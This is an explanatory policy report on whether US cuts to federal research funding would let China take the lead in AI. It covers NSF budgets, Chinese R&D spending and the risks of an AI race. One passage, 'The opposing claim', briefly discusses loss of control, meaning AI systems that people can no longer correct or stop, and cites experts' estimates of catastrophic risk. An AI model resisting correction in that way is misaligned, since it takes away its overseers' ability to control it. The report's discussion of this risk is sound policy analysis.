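# Would a US retreat from technological leadership let China lead in AI, and what would that mean for the risks of an AI race?

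## The claim that China would fill the gap, and what it assumes

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence. Their best models have traded first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. Many American politicians, scientists and executives believe that if the United States invests less in AI, quantum computing and microelectronics, China will take its place as the leader. This belief is older than today's chatbots. In 2016, Senator Ted Cruz warned a hearing against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence" to China, Russia and other governments, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Critics answer that trying to stay ahead is itself dangerous, because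 it gives companies and governments a reason to build AI faster than they learn to control it.

Both sides mostly have frontier models in mind, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train one, a company runs vast amounts of data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers improve. Training and using AI models takes compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to buyers abroad. Public research spending comes from governments, largely as grants to universities and laboratories, while private spending comes from companies and investors who expect a return.

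### Who makes the claim

The claim took its present form in the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, when federal science agencies froze grant reviews and dismissed staff. ASPI Strategist's *US cuts to science and technology could fast-track China's tech dominance* (2025), from an Australian think tank, focused on the likely harm from weakening the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for non-medical science. The NSF pays for 80 percent of fundamental computing research at American institutions, so weakening it would also weaken research in AI and quantum computing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Van Hollen and National Leaders in Science, Education, Industry Condemn Devastating Impacts* records a May 2025 event at which Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science director, called a proposed 55 percent cut to the agency "an embarrassing retreat from American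 leadership" in China's favour.

The fullest statement of this claim is *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (Foreign Affairs, 1 April 2026), an essay by Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer and former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reif starts from the view that the best innovation generally happens where the best science happens. In the United States, universities do more basic research than any other type of institution, and the federal government is its largest funder. Reif credits this system with the artificial neural networks inside today's AI. He also argues that visa crackdowns deter international students, who earn most American doctorates in computer science, engineering and mathematics. Meanwhile, Chinese researchers are increasingly staying in China. Among those at the leading AI conference who had taken their first degree in China, the share who had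 remained there rose from a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025.

His remaining reason is patient capital, meaning money from investors who will wait many years for a physical product to become profitable. American venture investors prefer software. In China, the state provides this long-term funding, partly through government guidance funds, which steer public and private money into chosen industries. Reif is worried about the trend, though he grants that the United States still spends more than any other country on basic research and that China has not managed to manufacture the leading-edge chips used to train the most advanced models.

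In *Reverse Sputnik*, Mathew Burrows (2026) of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares the US response to China with its response to the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. President Eisenhower began a campaign to expand American research and science teaching, and Burrows argues that Washington is now doing the opposite. He doubts that companies can make up the difference, because the sums are too large and companies favour research that promises a profit soon. In *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment*, Ostertag (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which campaigns for American industrial competitiveness, worries more about firms than about universities. She expects the loss of research leadership to make American companies less competitive in advanced industries, and calls for tripling tax credits for corporate research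 and providing more federal money.

In Congress, Democrats use the claim against the administration's research cuts. Castor (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that everything on its agenda, from chips to quantum computing, rests on research, and that without research Congress was merely "naming technologies for China to implement". Three weeks later the House science committee held a hearing titled "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science". Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, suggested adding "in the People's Republic of China" to the title, and said that major research universities had accepted 15 percent fewer PhD applicants than the year before.

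Republicans tend to agree that the American position is fragile, but for different reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson's concern is that heavy regulation, rather than a shortage of grants, would let China fill the gap. In March 2026 remarks published by Speaker Johnson's office (2026), he said that the window for American AI leadership "will not stay open indefinitely" and promised to regulate only where Congress must. Witnesses at Castor's hearing made a similar complaint, Magnier (2026) reported in *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*. They said state legislators had introduced over 1,700 AI bills, which could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians also use it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

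### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The United States invests less.
2. The lower investment slows American AI.
3. China does not slow down as well.
4. China therefore takes the lead.
5. A Chinese lead is worse than the alternatives.

Whether the United States is investing less depends on whether one counts public or private money. The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut the NSF by 55.8 percent but kept AI and quantum programmes at the previous year's level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress then rejected most of the cuts to science. But private investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025, by Lynch's figures, and most of it, nearly $286 billion, went to the United States. So the claim is about public research money, though the people who make it do not always say so.

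Those who expect public cuts to slow AI reason that companies build on university research. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that federal money draws in private investment by supporting research through the years before anyone can sell the results. If so, a cut would shrink total research investment instead of moving the work to companies. Sparing only the AI programmes would not help much, because AI also depends on research into networks, data management, programming languages and security, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Big Beautiful Blunder on AI Starving Science* points out. The administration's answer is to concentrate its spending. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House science committee in July that Washington must be "opinionated" about its priorities. According to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China*, he said that federal agencies had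 committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science.

The delay between cutting research and losing its benefits complicates this step. Burrows supports the case for spending with a Congressional Budget Office estimate that an extra dollar of non-defence research adds $11.50 to national output, but that return is spread over 30 years. Castor made a similar point about people when she said that nobody can decide in 2030 to have quantum engineers and find them ready in 2031. A cut in 2026 could have almost no effect on the frontier models of 2027 and still do serious damage by 2040.

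The next step in the argument assumes that China's pace is independent of America's, which may be wrong. One witness before a House committee described China as a fast follower, a country that advances more easily by using what the leader has already shown, published, sold or leaked. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on that hearing, argues that if this description is right, each American acceleration speeds China up too. By the same reasoning, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, though how much is unclear. An agreement could also slow both countries. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wants international limits on AI because he distrusts unilateral ones. He said in November 2026 that the outcome is "obvious" if American companies accept guardrails and China does not, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous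 place"*.

Even if America slows and China does not, who leads will depend on the measure. Ostertag reports from OECD data that China spent $1.03 trillion on research and development in 2024 and the United States $1.01 trillion, at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels. In the same data, the United States spent a larger share of its economy, 3.4 percent compared with China's 2.7 percent.

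Politicians use different measures to judge which country is ahead. Castor compares total research spending and finds China ahead. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, says funding alone does not measure success, but then cites private investment in AI companies, where the American figure is more than 23 times the Chinese one. Private investment leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. Lynch gives an estimate of $912 billion for China's guidance funds between 2000 and 2023, across all industries, not just AI.

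Other measures also disagree about which country leads. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web (2026), while Chinese applicants filed 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents and Chinese factories installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did. People in the industry often estimate how many months Chinese models are behind. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) calls such estimates highly subjective and treats the rate of progress, which has favoured China over the past decade, as equally important.

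A further question is why a Chinese lead would be bad, and compared with what. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, opened a hearing in June 2025 by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes will lead the future of AI. The case in the Brookings essay is economic and military: a China far ahead in most areas of AI could entrench itself in world markets from electric cars to data centres, and the United States would find it harder to defend its allies in the western Pacific. But the essay also says the United States does not have to be the uncontested leader, so long as it is not a clear laggard. On that view, the harm comes from falling far behind, and a narrow Chinese lead or a tie might do fairly little harm.

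### The opposing claim

Opponents of racing also fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the companies themselves admit that success carries a good chance of ending human life, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. These are judgements that can't be checked against past cases, because no superintelligence has existed.

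A race here means a contest in which each side's speed depends on its fear that the other will get there first. Fitzpatrick described this among companies, which know that guardrails are necessary but don't want to adopt them alone and lose to a competitor without them. The same fear between countries can reduce the time spent on testing just as the models become harder to oversee.

Someone who believes all this can accept the first four steps of the argument for staying ahead but would dispute the fifth, because a Chinese lead may be bad and still be better than a disaster that neither country can stop. They would also have a smaller objection to the third step, because Chinese developers in a race hurry partly in response to American ones. Defenders of the American lead reply that slowing down at home does not remove the danger if a Chinese company then builds the same system with weaker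 safeguards. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a close race adds to the risk of losing control and how much that risk changes with which country leads, neither of which is known.

IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports a December 2026 speech by Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee. He said losing to China would be a "nightmare", partly because Congress cannot regulate or tax AI if Chinese models become the default. But he also said the outcome will be bad whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that exceeds human capabilities.

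### Three things called retreat

Prabhakar used "retreat" for cuts to public research money. Others apply the same language to pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to do this. Speaker Johnson objected that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The Chinese experts Qi consulted thought both Americans wanted to contain China. Some members of Congress would go much further than Amodei. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill that would require developers to stop training any system that takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had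 its staff and safety rules in place.

Selling China chips it could use to catch up is a separate issue. In January 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by allowing exports of certain less advanced AI chips to China. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, also wants to keep American AI chips from China, and said in June that doing so would let the United States extend its lead, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). The opposing theory, as the former diplomat Stephan Lang explained it to Roll Call, is that it is better to keep China dependent on American technology than to push it to develop its own.

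These policies involve different steps of the five-step argument. Research cuts work slowly, through universities and the supply of trained people. Pacing deliberately and immediately slows the development of frontier models, even in a year when public and private spending both rise. Chip sales speed China up but need not slow American AI, so the first two steps don't apply to them. We can therefore infer little about the other two policies from evidence that one is harmful, and a person can consistently reject one and support another. In his December speech, for example, Khanna wanted America to stay ahead, called for a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI, and blamed the chipmaker Nvidia for ignoring the smuggling of its products.

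## US research budgets in 2026 and 2027

Whether US public investment in research is falling depends on which of three figures is used: the amount the White House requests for each agency, the amount Congress appropriates, or the amount the agency obligates. An appropriation gives the agency legal authority to spend, and the agency obligates the money when it signs grants and contracts. At the NSF, appropriations and obligations are normally close, but they diverged in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September.

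### Requests and appropriations

For 2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for the NSF, 57 percent less than the $9.06 billion Congress had passed for 2025. Some accounts give the cut as 56 percent because they exclude $234 million for construction that never became available.

Congress refused the cut in a bipartisan deal in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The deal gave NSF $8.75 billion, less than 1 percent below what it had available in 2025, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The White House had also wanted to cut federal research spending as a whole by 21 percent. The bills before the Senate that January cut it by 3.6 percent and raised funding for basic research by 2.4 percent, according to an analysis by the American Association for the Advancement of Science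 in Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump's efforts to slash research funding*.

In April the White House again asked for almost the same cut to the NSF, requesting $3.96 billion for 2027, 55 percent below 2025. Some published totals are $4.86 billion because they include a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. The NSF estimated that it would award about 2,100 research grants instead of 5,800, and that an applicant's chance of winning one would fall from 18 percent to 7 percent. It also estimated that it would support 13,000 graduate students instead of 40,200, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers instead of 4,500.

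| Fiscal year | White House request | Congress appropriated | NSF obligated for research | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.35bn | $9.06bn | – | 10,937 |
| 2025 | $10.18bn | $8.83bn | $8.3bn | 8,647 |
| 2026 | $3.90bn | $8.75bn | $6.4bn | 6,218 |
| 2027 | $3.96bn | undecided on 4 December 2026 | – | – |

*Budget figures from NSF; the last two columns come from a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, discussed below.*

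Presidents' budget requests are a poor guide to what Congress will do. Congress gave the NSF more than Trump requested in all four budgets of his first term, and less than Biden requested in the next four. Over those eight years, the requests ranged from $6.7 billion to $11.4 billion, while the appropriations stayed between $7.8 billion and $9.9 billion. Joel Widder, a long-time advocate for the agency, concludes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that its standing in the executive branch has collapsed but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". However, the committees never gave it the growth that Congress had planned. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for 2026, about twice what the NSF received.

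For 2027, House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut that would leave about $7 billion, while the Republican-led Senate committee proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 13 November 2026). The Senate draft would provide $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

Neither proposal was close to becoming law shortly before temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The dispute had little to do with science. Henderson (2026) reported in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* that the biggest obstacle on 4 December was a Democratic demand to limit money for the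 war with Iran. CBS News wrote in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* that another stopgap at current spending levels appeared inevitable, and the White House said it could run until 31 March.

That would leave the decision to a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Patty Murray, the Senate's senior Democratic appropriator, wants this to give her party the most leverage over the 2027 budget, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Topline* (2026). A 55 percent cut therefore looks very unlikely to become law.

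### The money that NSF did not spend

Appropriations are no longer a reliable guide to spending. The NSF ended fiscal 2026 with more than $1 billion unobligated, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026). The agency obligated 23 percent less research money than the year before, and the number of awards fell by 43 percent in two years. These figures come from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants. The New York Times reported that the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, while an August document from the White House budget office estimated that the agency would carry $1.7 billion into 2027.

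After the president signs a spending bill, the budget office must approve a spending plan for each agency before the agency can use the money, a step called apportionment. Last year the office also restricted what agencies can spend automatically while they wait to essentials such as salaries (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NIH funding in limbo and what it means for your grants*). The NSF received its approval in the second half of February, nearly five months into the fiscal year.

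NSF employees told Representative Zoe Lofgren's staff that grantmaking was slow because of this late start, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion in research funds*, which retells a report in The Hill. But the late start can't be the whole reason, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, waited longer than the NSF for approval and still spent its entire budget for outside research, about $34 billion. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the difference shows how much depends on the restrictions Congress writes into a spending bill. If he is right, those restrictions could matter as much to the NSF in 2027 as the gap between the House and Senate totals.

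The NSF says it kept the money for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". Nature had reported that about $1 billion would pay for Grand Research Challenges, a White House programme. At a July hearing, Lofgren asked Kratsios, the White House science director, about such a plan. He replied that he was not familiar with the details at the NSF and that the White House does not choose which proposals the agency funds, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*.

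The NSF has two years to spend a research appropriation, so it can still award the 2026 money until September 2027. If it does, some laboratories will have lost a year, and others will never get the grants they would have won under the old priorities. Two sources told The New York Times that the administration wants the money for fields including AI and quantum computing. If so, the 2026 slowdown would cut funding for general science and might increase it for the technologies in which Americans fear a Chinese lead.

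The administration also cancelled grants that researchers already held. Around April 2025, the agency started ending projects that did not fit the new administration's policies. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, describes "mass" cancellations across the government's research agencies. Cancellations do damage faster than a fall in new awards because they stop work halfway and leave students and staff without the pay they were counting on.

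Congress also cut the NSF account that pays for employees and support services by about a fifth, from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026. These figures don't show how many people left, but a smaller staff will find it harder to review proposals and clear a backlog. The agency has had no permanent director since April 2025. In November 2026 the Senate health committee's chairman cancelled a vote on the president's nominee, and the acting head will leave at the end of the year, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 23, 2026* (2026).

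### AI and quantum research at the NSF

The 2027 request would cut the NSF's funding for AI research by 32 percent, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, and for quantum research by 37 percent, from $365 million to $231 million. The agency had not yet set its 2026 figures for either field when it published the request.

The request nonetheless calls AI and quantum research "Frontier Initiatives", the agency's highest priorities. They are priorities in that most of the agency's other research would be cut more. AI funding would fall by a third, but its share of the agency's budget would rise from 11 percent to 17 percent. The computing directorate would lose 63 percent of its funding, mathematics and physical sciences 67 percent, and engineering 75 percent. Research on advanced materials and manufacturing, which includes microelectronics, would lose 70 percent, while polar programmes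 would lose only 13 percent. The AI total exceeds the $346 million that would remain for the entire computing directorate because the NSF counts AI work anywhere in the agency, including education and equipment.

Money is also moving toward applied work within the budgets that Congress did pass. The NSF's main research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026. Over that period, according to calculations in Widder's *IMHO* (2026), its technology directorate, which helps turn research into products, grew by 46 percent, while the six older research directorates lost 16 percent. Congress had told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent, but all six lost more than that. The technology directorate's gain equals about a third of their loss. Most of the rest went to cross-agency programmes, support services and polar research.

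New programmes follow the same priorities. In August 2026 the NSF launched a $100 million programme of regional hubs that will give researchers and students access to AI computing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*. The administration has also announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, teams that will work on large scientific problems. The first funding calls were for quantum systems and for instruments that use quantum and AI technology, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. These sums are far smaller than the Genesis Mission's $5 billion. An American mathematician could therefore lose a grant in a year when federal spending on AI rises.

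### Private money beside public money

Technology companies, by contrast, are increasing their spending. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. At a rate of $725 billion a year, the four companies would spend the NSF's annual budget in under five days, and the $310 million that the NSF's AI research would lose in less than four hours.

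This comparison shows which side has more money, but it does not measure research. Capital spending pays for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Those assets are spread across many countries and support services that include ordinary cloud storage. The $286 billion of American private AI investment in Lynch's figures is money that investors put into companies, which may spend it on salaries or marketing. Neither sum shows how much companies spend on research that others can read and use.

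Public money can also attract private money. The NSF says that $135 million for nine regional technology centres brought in over $1.5 billion in matching commitments from companies, charities and local governments within two years, or about $11 for each federal dollar. But these are promises that the agency counted itself, and some partners would probably have invested in the same regions anyway. The figure supports the idea that public and private research grow together, though it does not show how much private money would disappear after a cut.

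### How federal research reaches AI

Federal research contributes to AI in several ways, some much slower than others.

The slowest route is through basic results. A government grant pays a university group to study a question with no product in view. The group publishes, other groups build on the work, and eventually a company finds a use for it. Neural networks spent decades in universities before anyone made much money from them. The NSF gives an example from chipmaking, where manufacturers use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch circuits into silicon. Years of NSF-funded work on controlling plasma taught engineers enough to scale up a more precise form of etching for mass production. An agency asking for money picks its successes, and this example doesn't show how often such research leads nowhere. But it does illustrate why sparing only the AI budget from cuts is risky, since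 nobody would have classified a plasma experiment as AI research.

Research funding produces trained people sooner. Professors use grants to pay doctoral students, who learn by doing the research and then take jobs in companies, universities or government. At the industry-university centres that the NSF supports, member companies hire about 30 percent of students when they finish training. A doctorate takes around five or six years, so each student a university turns away in 2026 means one fewer trained researcher in about 2032. Losses could start earlier, because students contribute to research while they train.

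Shared computing facilities matter most to people outside the large companies. University researchers can't build their own data centres, and they can't test ideas on large models without access to one. The 2027 budget request includes $81 million to continue building a national computing facility for academic research. Construction takes years, but a cut to the operating budget of a running machine affects researchers within months.

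Work on standards and testing has the fastest effect, because companies can adopt new methods as soon as they are published. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops ways to measure and compare new technologies, received $1.85 billion from Congress for 2026, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). The Senate's summary for 2027 lists $1.1 billion, though it may leave out some of the accounts in the earlier total. A shortage of testing might not slow AI development at all, but it would leave the public with less independent knowledge of what the models can do. That matters more for the risk of losing control of AI than for whether the US or China leads.

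Existing grants delay the effect of a cut. The average NSF research grant lasts three years, so laboratories that won grants in 2024 can keep working on them into 2027 even if their next application fails. The full effect of the fall in awards should therefore appear around 2028 or 2029, and would be smaller if the budget recovered before then.

### Are researchers leaving or staying away?

There is real evidence that researchers are already going elsewhere, but it is hard to connect to these budgets. Reif's conference figures, which show more Chinese AI researchers staying at home, compare 2019 with 2025. The budget cuts began in 2025, and most people who presented work that year had chosen where to live long before. Better jobs in China and earlier American visa policy are likelier causes.

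The fall in doctoral admissions that Lofgren cited fits the timing better. Universities pay many science students from grants, and a department that expects fewer grants will admit fewer students. But the NSF directly supports only about 4 percent of American graduate students in science and engineering, so its 2027 request would take funding from under 3 percent of them. The share must be much higher in computer science, which depends far more on the agency.

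Immigration rules could matter more than research budgets, because so many doctoral students in these fields come from abroad. A restored NSF budget would do little for American AI if the students it is meant to support could not enter the country or stay to work. The administration has tried to impose a fee on H-1B visas, the usual work visa for skilled foreigners, but AIP reported that a second judge had blocked it by early October.

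### Does private spending make the cuts irrelevant?

The NSF's budget will have almost no effect on the frontier models of the next two or three years, and could not plausibly give China the lead in that time. Companies train these models with their own chips, data and employees. The average NSF research grant is $192,400 a year, which would not pay for a serious attempt at a frontier model. The people who will work on the models of 2027 have already finished their training.

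Companies also do some basic research themselves, and they can afford experiments on the behaviour of very large models that universities can't. So private money can sometimes replace public money.

Company funding is only a partial replacement, though, because a company has little reason to pay for research that its competitors can use for free or that may take twenty years to become a product. It has even less reason to train a student who may join another firm. The Congressional Budget Office estimate that Burrows cites covers all kinds of research, so it does not give the return on AI grants. But the benefits it counts arrive over 30 years, and companies tend to neglect such long-term investments.

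Quantum computing is more exposed than AI to cuts in federal research funding. Useful machines are further off, the open problems are closer to physics than to engineering, and there is no comparable private investment to mask the effects of a cut. Losing a third of the NSF's quantum funding would matter more to that field than losing a third of its AI funding would matter to frontier models.

How much the delayed losses matter depends on how quickly AI advances. People who expect AI systems to do most research by the early 2030s will worry less about a missing class of doctoral students than about chips, electricity and the companies' own work. The losses are more worrying if progress stalls until scientists find new methods, since many earlier methods came from universities. The budget figures can't show which is more likely, but the harm they indicate falls mostly in the 2030s, well after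 most of the races politicians say they are trying to win.

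## Chinese public spending on research and AI

China spent slightly more on research than the United States in 2024, $1.03 trillion to $1.01 trillion, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects research statistics. These totals cover research in all fields, whether governments, companies or universities paid for it, so they don't isolate spending on AI or spending by the state. China's lead is small enough that a different currency conversion could erase it.

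China spent a total of 3.63 trillion yuan on research and development in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). At the OECD's purchasing power parity for that year, about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, that is 102 percent of the American total. It would be 90 to 95 percent at the 2020 parity of about 4 yuan, and about 50 percent at market exchange rates. The OECD generally prefers parities to market rates because currency markets are volatile, but it warns that its parities reflect prices across the whole economy rather than research prices, and that it may revise them significantly.

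The speed of China's rise also depends on the conversion. At market rates, Chinese research spending rose from 8 percent of the American level in 2004 to 44 percent in 2014, but only to 50 percent by 2024. At PPP, it rose from about 72 percent to rough parity in the past decade, according to a South China Morning Post editorial cited in ChinaTechNews' *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). The yuan's fall against the dollar in those years explains part of the difference.

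Total spending on research and development in China rose by 8.2 percent in 2025 to 3.93 trillion yuan, or 2.8 percent of GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年全国研究与试验发展经费投入增长8.2%* (2026). More than 81 percent went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes. Basic research received only 7.2 percent but grew faster than the total, by 13.3 percent.

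In CCTV News' *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势* (2026), the bureau's own statistician Luo Qiushi still ranked China second to the United States in research and development spending, which makes sense if he was using market exchange rates. He put average annual growth from 2021 to 2025 at 10.0 percent in China and 8.4 percent in the United States, a narrower gap than most warnings in Washington suggest.

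### State money and state direction

Companies accounted for 77.4 percent of China's research spending in 2025, government institutes for 11.6 percent and universities for 8.7 percent. Luo puts the American company share at 77.6 percent. These shares show who carried out the research, not necessarily who paid for it. A company can work under a government contract, and a university can take money from a company.

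The two governments' shares of research funding are just as similar. In 2022 the Chinese government funded 17.8 percent of the country's research and the American government 18.1 percent, according to US National Science Board data used in Roger Pielke's *China and the Endless Frontier* (2026). For 2023, Sargent's testimony to the House science committee puts the US federal share at 18.3 percent ($172 billion of $940 billion) and the private share at 75.5 percent.

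The two governments differ more in their influence over money that does not come from their budgets. State-owned companies that China's central government runs directly spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's SOEs administered by central government expand R&D investment* (2026). That is equivalent to more than a third of all company research in China, if the agencies behind the two figures count research the same way. It excludes firms owned by provinces and cities. Private companies also have reasons to follow official priorities, such as tax breaks, cheap land and the prospect of government customers. Luo wants public money to guide where others invest in research.

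Money that a Chinese company spends on research may be state money, private money that officials have steered, or private money that would have gone to the same project anyway. The national totals don't separate the three.

Public science budgets are growing more slowly than total research spending. Chinese governments spent 1.32 trillion yuan on science and technology in 2025, 4.4 percent more than in 2024, and local governments provided two-thirds of it. This equals a third of national research spending, but the state funded less than a fifth of research in 2022, so much of the money probably goes to activities that do not count as research. The central government spent 447 billion yuan according to the bureau, but 388 billion according to the budget report of the Ministry of Finance (2026). The bureau also counts science spending under other budget headings, which probably explains some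 of the gap.

American public research spending is flat or falling. Gowder, writing for the research-policy organisation SSTI, reports a preliminary figure of $194 billion for federal research spending in fiscal 2025, almost the same as the year before and therefore lower after inflation. The OECD, which counts budgets instead of money committed, found a fall of 7.9 percent after inflation. China's public research spending is not slowing down alongside that of the United States, though its growth is fairly modest.

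### Three conversions of the same budget

Pielke, a political scientist who studies science policy, compared only government spending on research in 2022. The US government spent about $167 billion, and the Chinese government spent about 545 billion yuan, which he converted into dollars in three ways.

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | Chinese government-funded research | Share of US level |
|---|---|---|---|
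| Market exchange rate | 6.7 | $81bn | 49% |
| PPP for the whole economy | 3.8 | $144bn | 86% |
| PPP for research | 2.8 | $192bn | 115% |

*Dollar figures and shares from Pielke. The yuan amounts are approximate and follow from his totals and the 2022 market rate.*

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a budget of 6.7 million yuan, or $1 million at the market exchange rate. The dollar figure is a fair measure of what the laboratory can buy if it spends everything on imported microscopes, which cost about the same everywhere. But if it spends everything on young researchers, who earn less in China, it can hire many more of them than an American laboratory could for $1 million.

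The whole-economy PPP corrects for this by comparing the price of a broad basket of goods and services, including food, rent and haircuts. On that basis, the laboratory has about $1.8 million. This assumes that research is cheaper in China by the same proportion as everything else, which there is no particular reason to expect.

Pielke built the research PPP for his essay. This kind of conversion compares the prices of what laboratories buy, mainly people's time, and with it the figure for the laboratory comes to about $2.4 million. It comes closest to answering the right question, but it relies on one author's choices about which prices to include and how to weight them. If it uses salaries to measure prices, it also assumes that an hour of research in China is worth as much as an hour in the United States.

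For AI, the best conversion depends on the project. A university group working on new algorithms mostly pays salaries, so the research PPP may suit it. A company training a frontier model needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and a yuan buys no more of these than the market rate implies. Export controls may reduce that further. For frontier AI, Pielke's 115 percent therefore probably overstates what Chinese public money can buy, and 49 percent is likely closer.

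Even his highest figure is well below the one in CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model*, which puts Chinese government research spending in 2023 at over 1.5 times the US level. The gap may arise because CSIS counted research done in government laboratories, whoever paid for it. China does more of its research in such laboratories, whereas universities and companies do much of the research the US government funds. A politician could accurately describe either ratio as a comparison of "government research spending".

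### Is more federal money the right response?

Pielke doubts that calls for more federal research money will win public support or work as a response to China. The first of his three reasons is that China's government already funds research at a level comparable to Washington's and increases its budgets every year, so a larger American budget would not restore the old US lead in funding.

Pielke also thinks the direction of American science has become unstable. In a new report, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state agency that funds basic research, credits the country's gains to the continuity of its institutions. Pielke thinks the United States has moved towards science directed by the government of the day, so priorities change with elections. For example, Congress funded the NSF for 2026, but the agency held back much of the money for new priorities. The Chinese agency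 has an interest in praising Chinese institutions, but Pielke's argument about the United States does not depend on its report.

His last reason is legitimacy. Public research depends on taxpayers believing they get something in return. He argues that polarisation has weakened this belief in the West, and more money would not restore it.

The Chinese report also contains evidence that spending is a poor guide to results. In 2023 China spent only about 23 percent as much as the United States on fundamental research at market exchange rates, or 57 percent using Pielke's research PPP. Yet its share of the world's fundamental research articles rose from 0.9 percent in 1985 to 32.6 percent in 2024, while the American share fell from 39.9 to 18.9 percent. China also contributed to 44.1 percent of the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers in 2024, compared with 40.9 percent for the United States. Citation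 counts can favor large research communities, however, because researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country.

Caroline Wagner, a policy scholar at Ohio State University, makes the best opposing case in *China Surpasses US in Research Spending*, though she wrote it before Pielke's essay appeared. She doesn't see Chinese investment as the problem, because more science benefits everyone, but she worries that the United States is losing the ability to use that science. Understanding a new result from Beijing takes people who work on similar problems, so a country that has closed its laboratories and stopped training researchers can't simply read the paper and copy the result. Federal research spending fell from 1.86 percent of the economy in 1964 to about 0.66 percent in 2021, and companies have meanwhile published less of their work.

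This answers the argument from scale, because a smaller budget could still leave the country worse off even if no budget could restore the old American lead. It does not answer Pielke's other objections, about how Washington chooses what to fund and whether voters will support it. Wagner wants scientists to move and share ideas more freely, which would not necessarily cost much.

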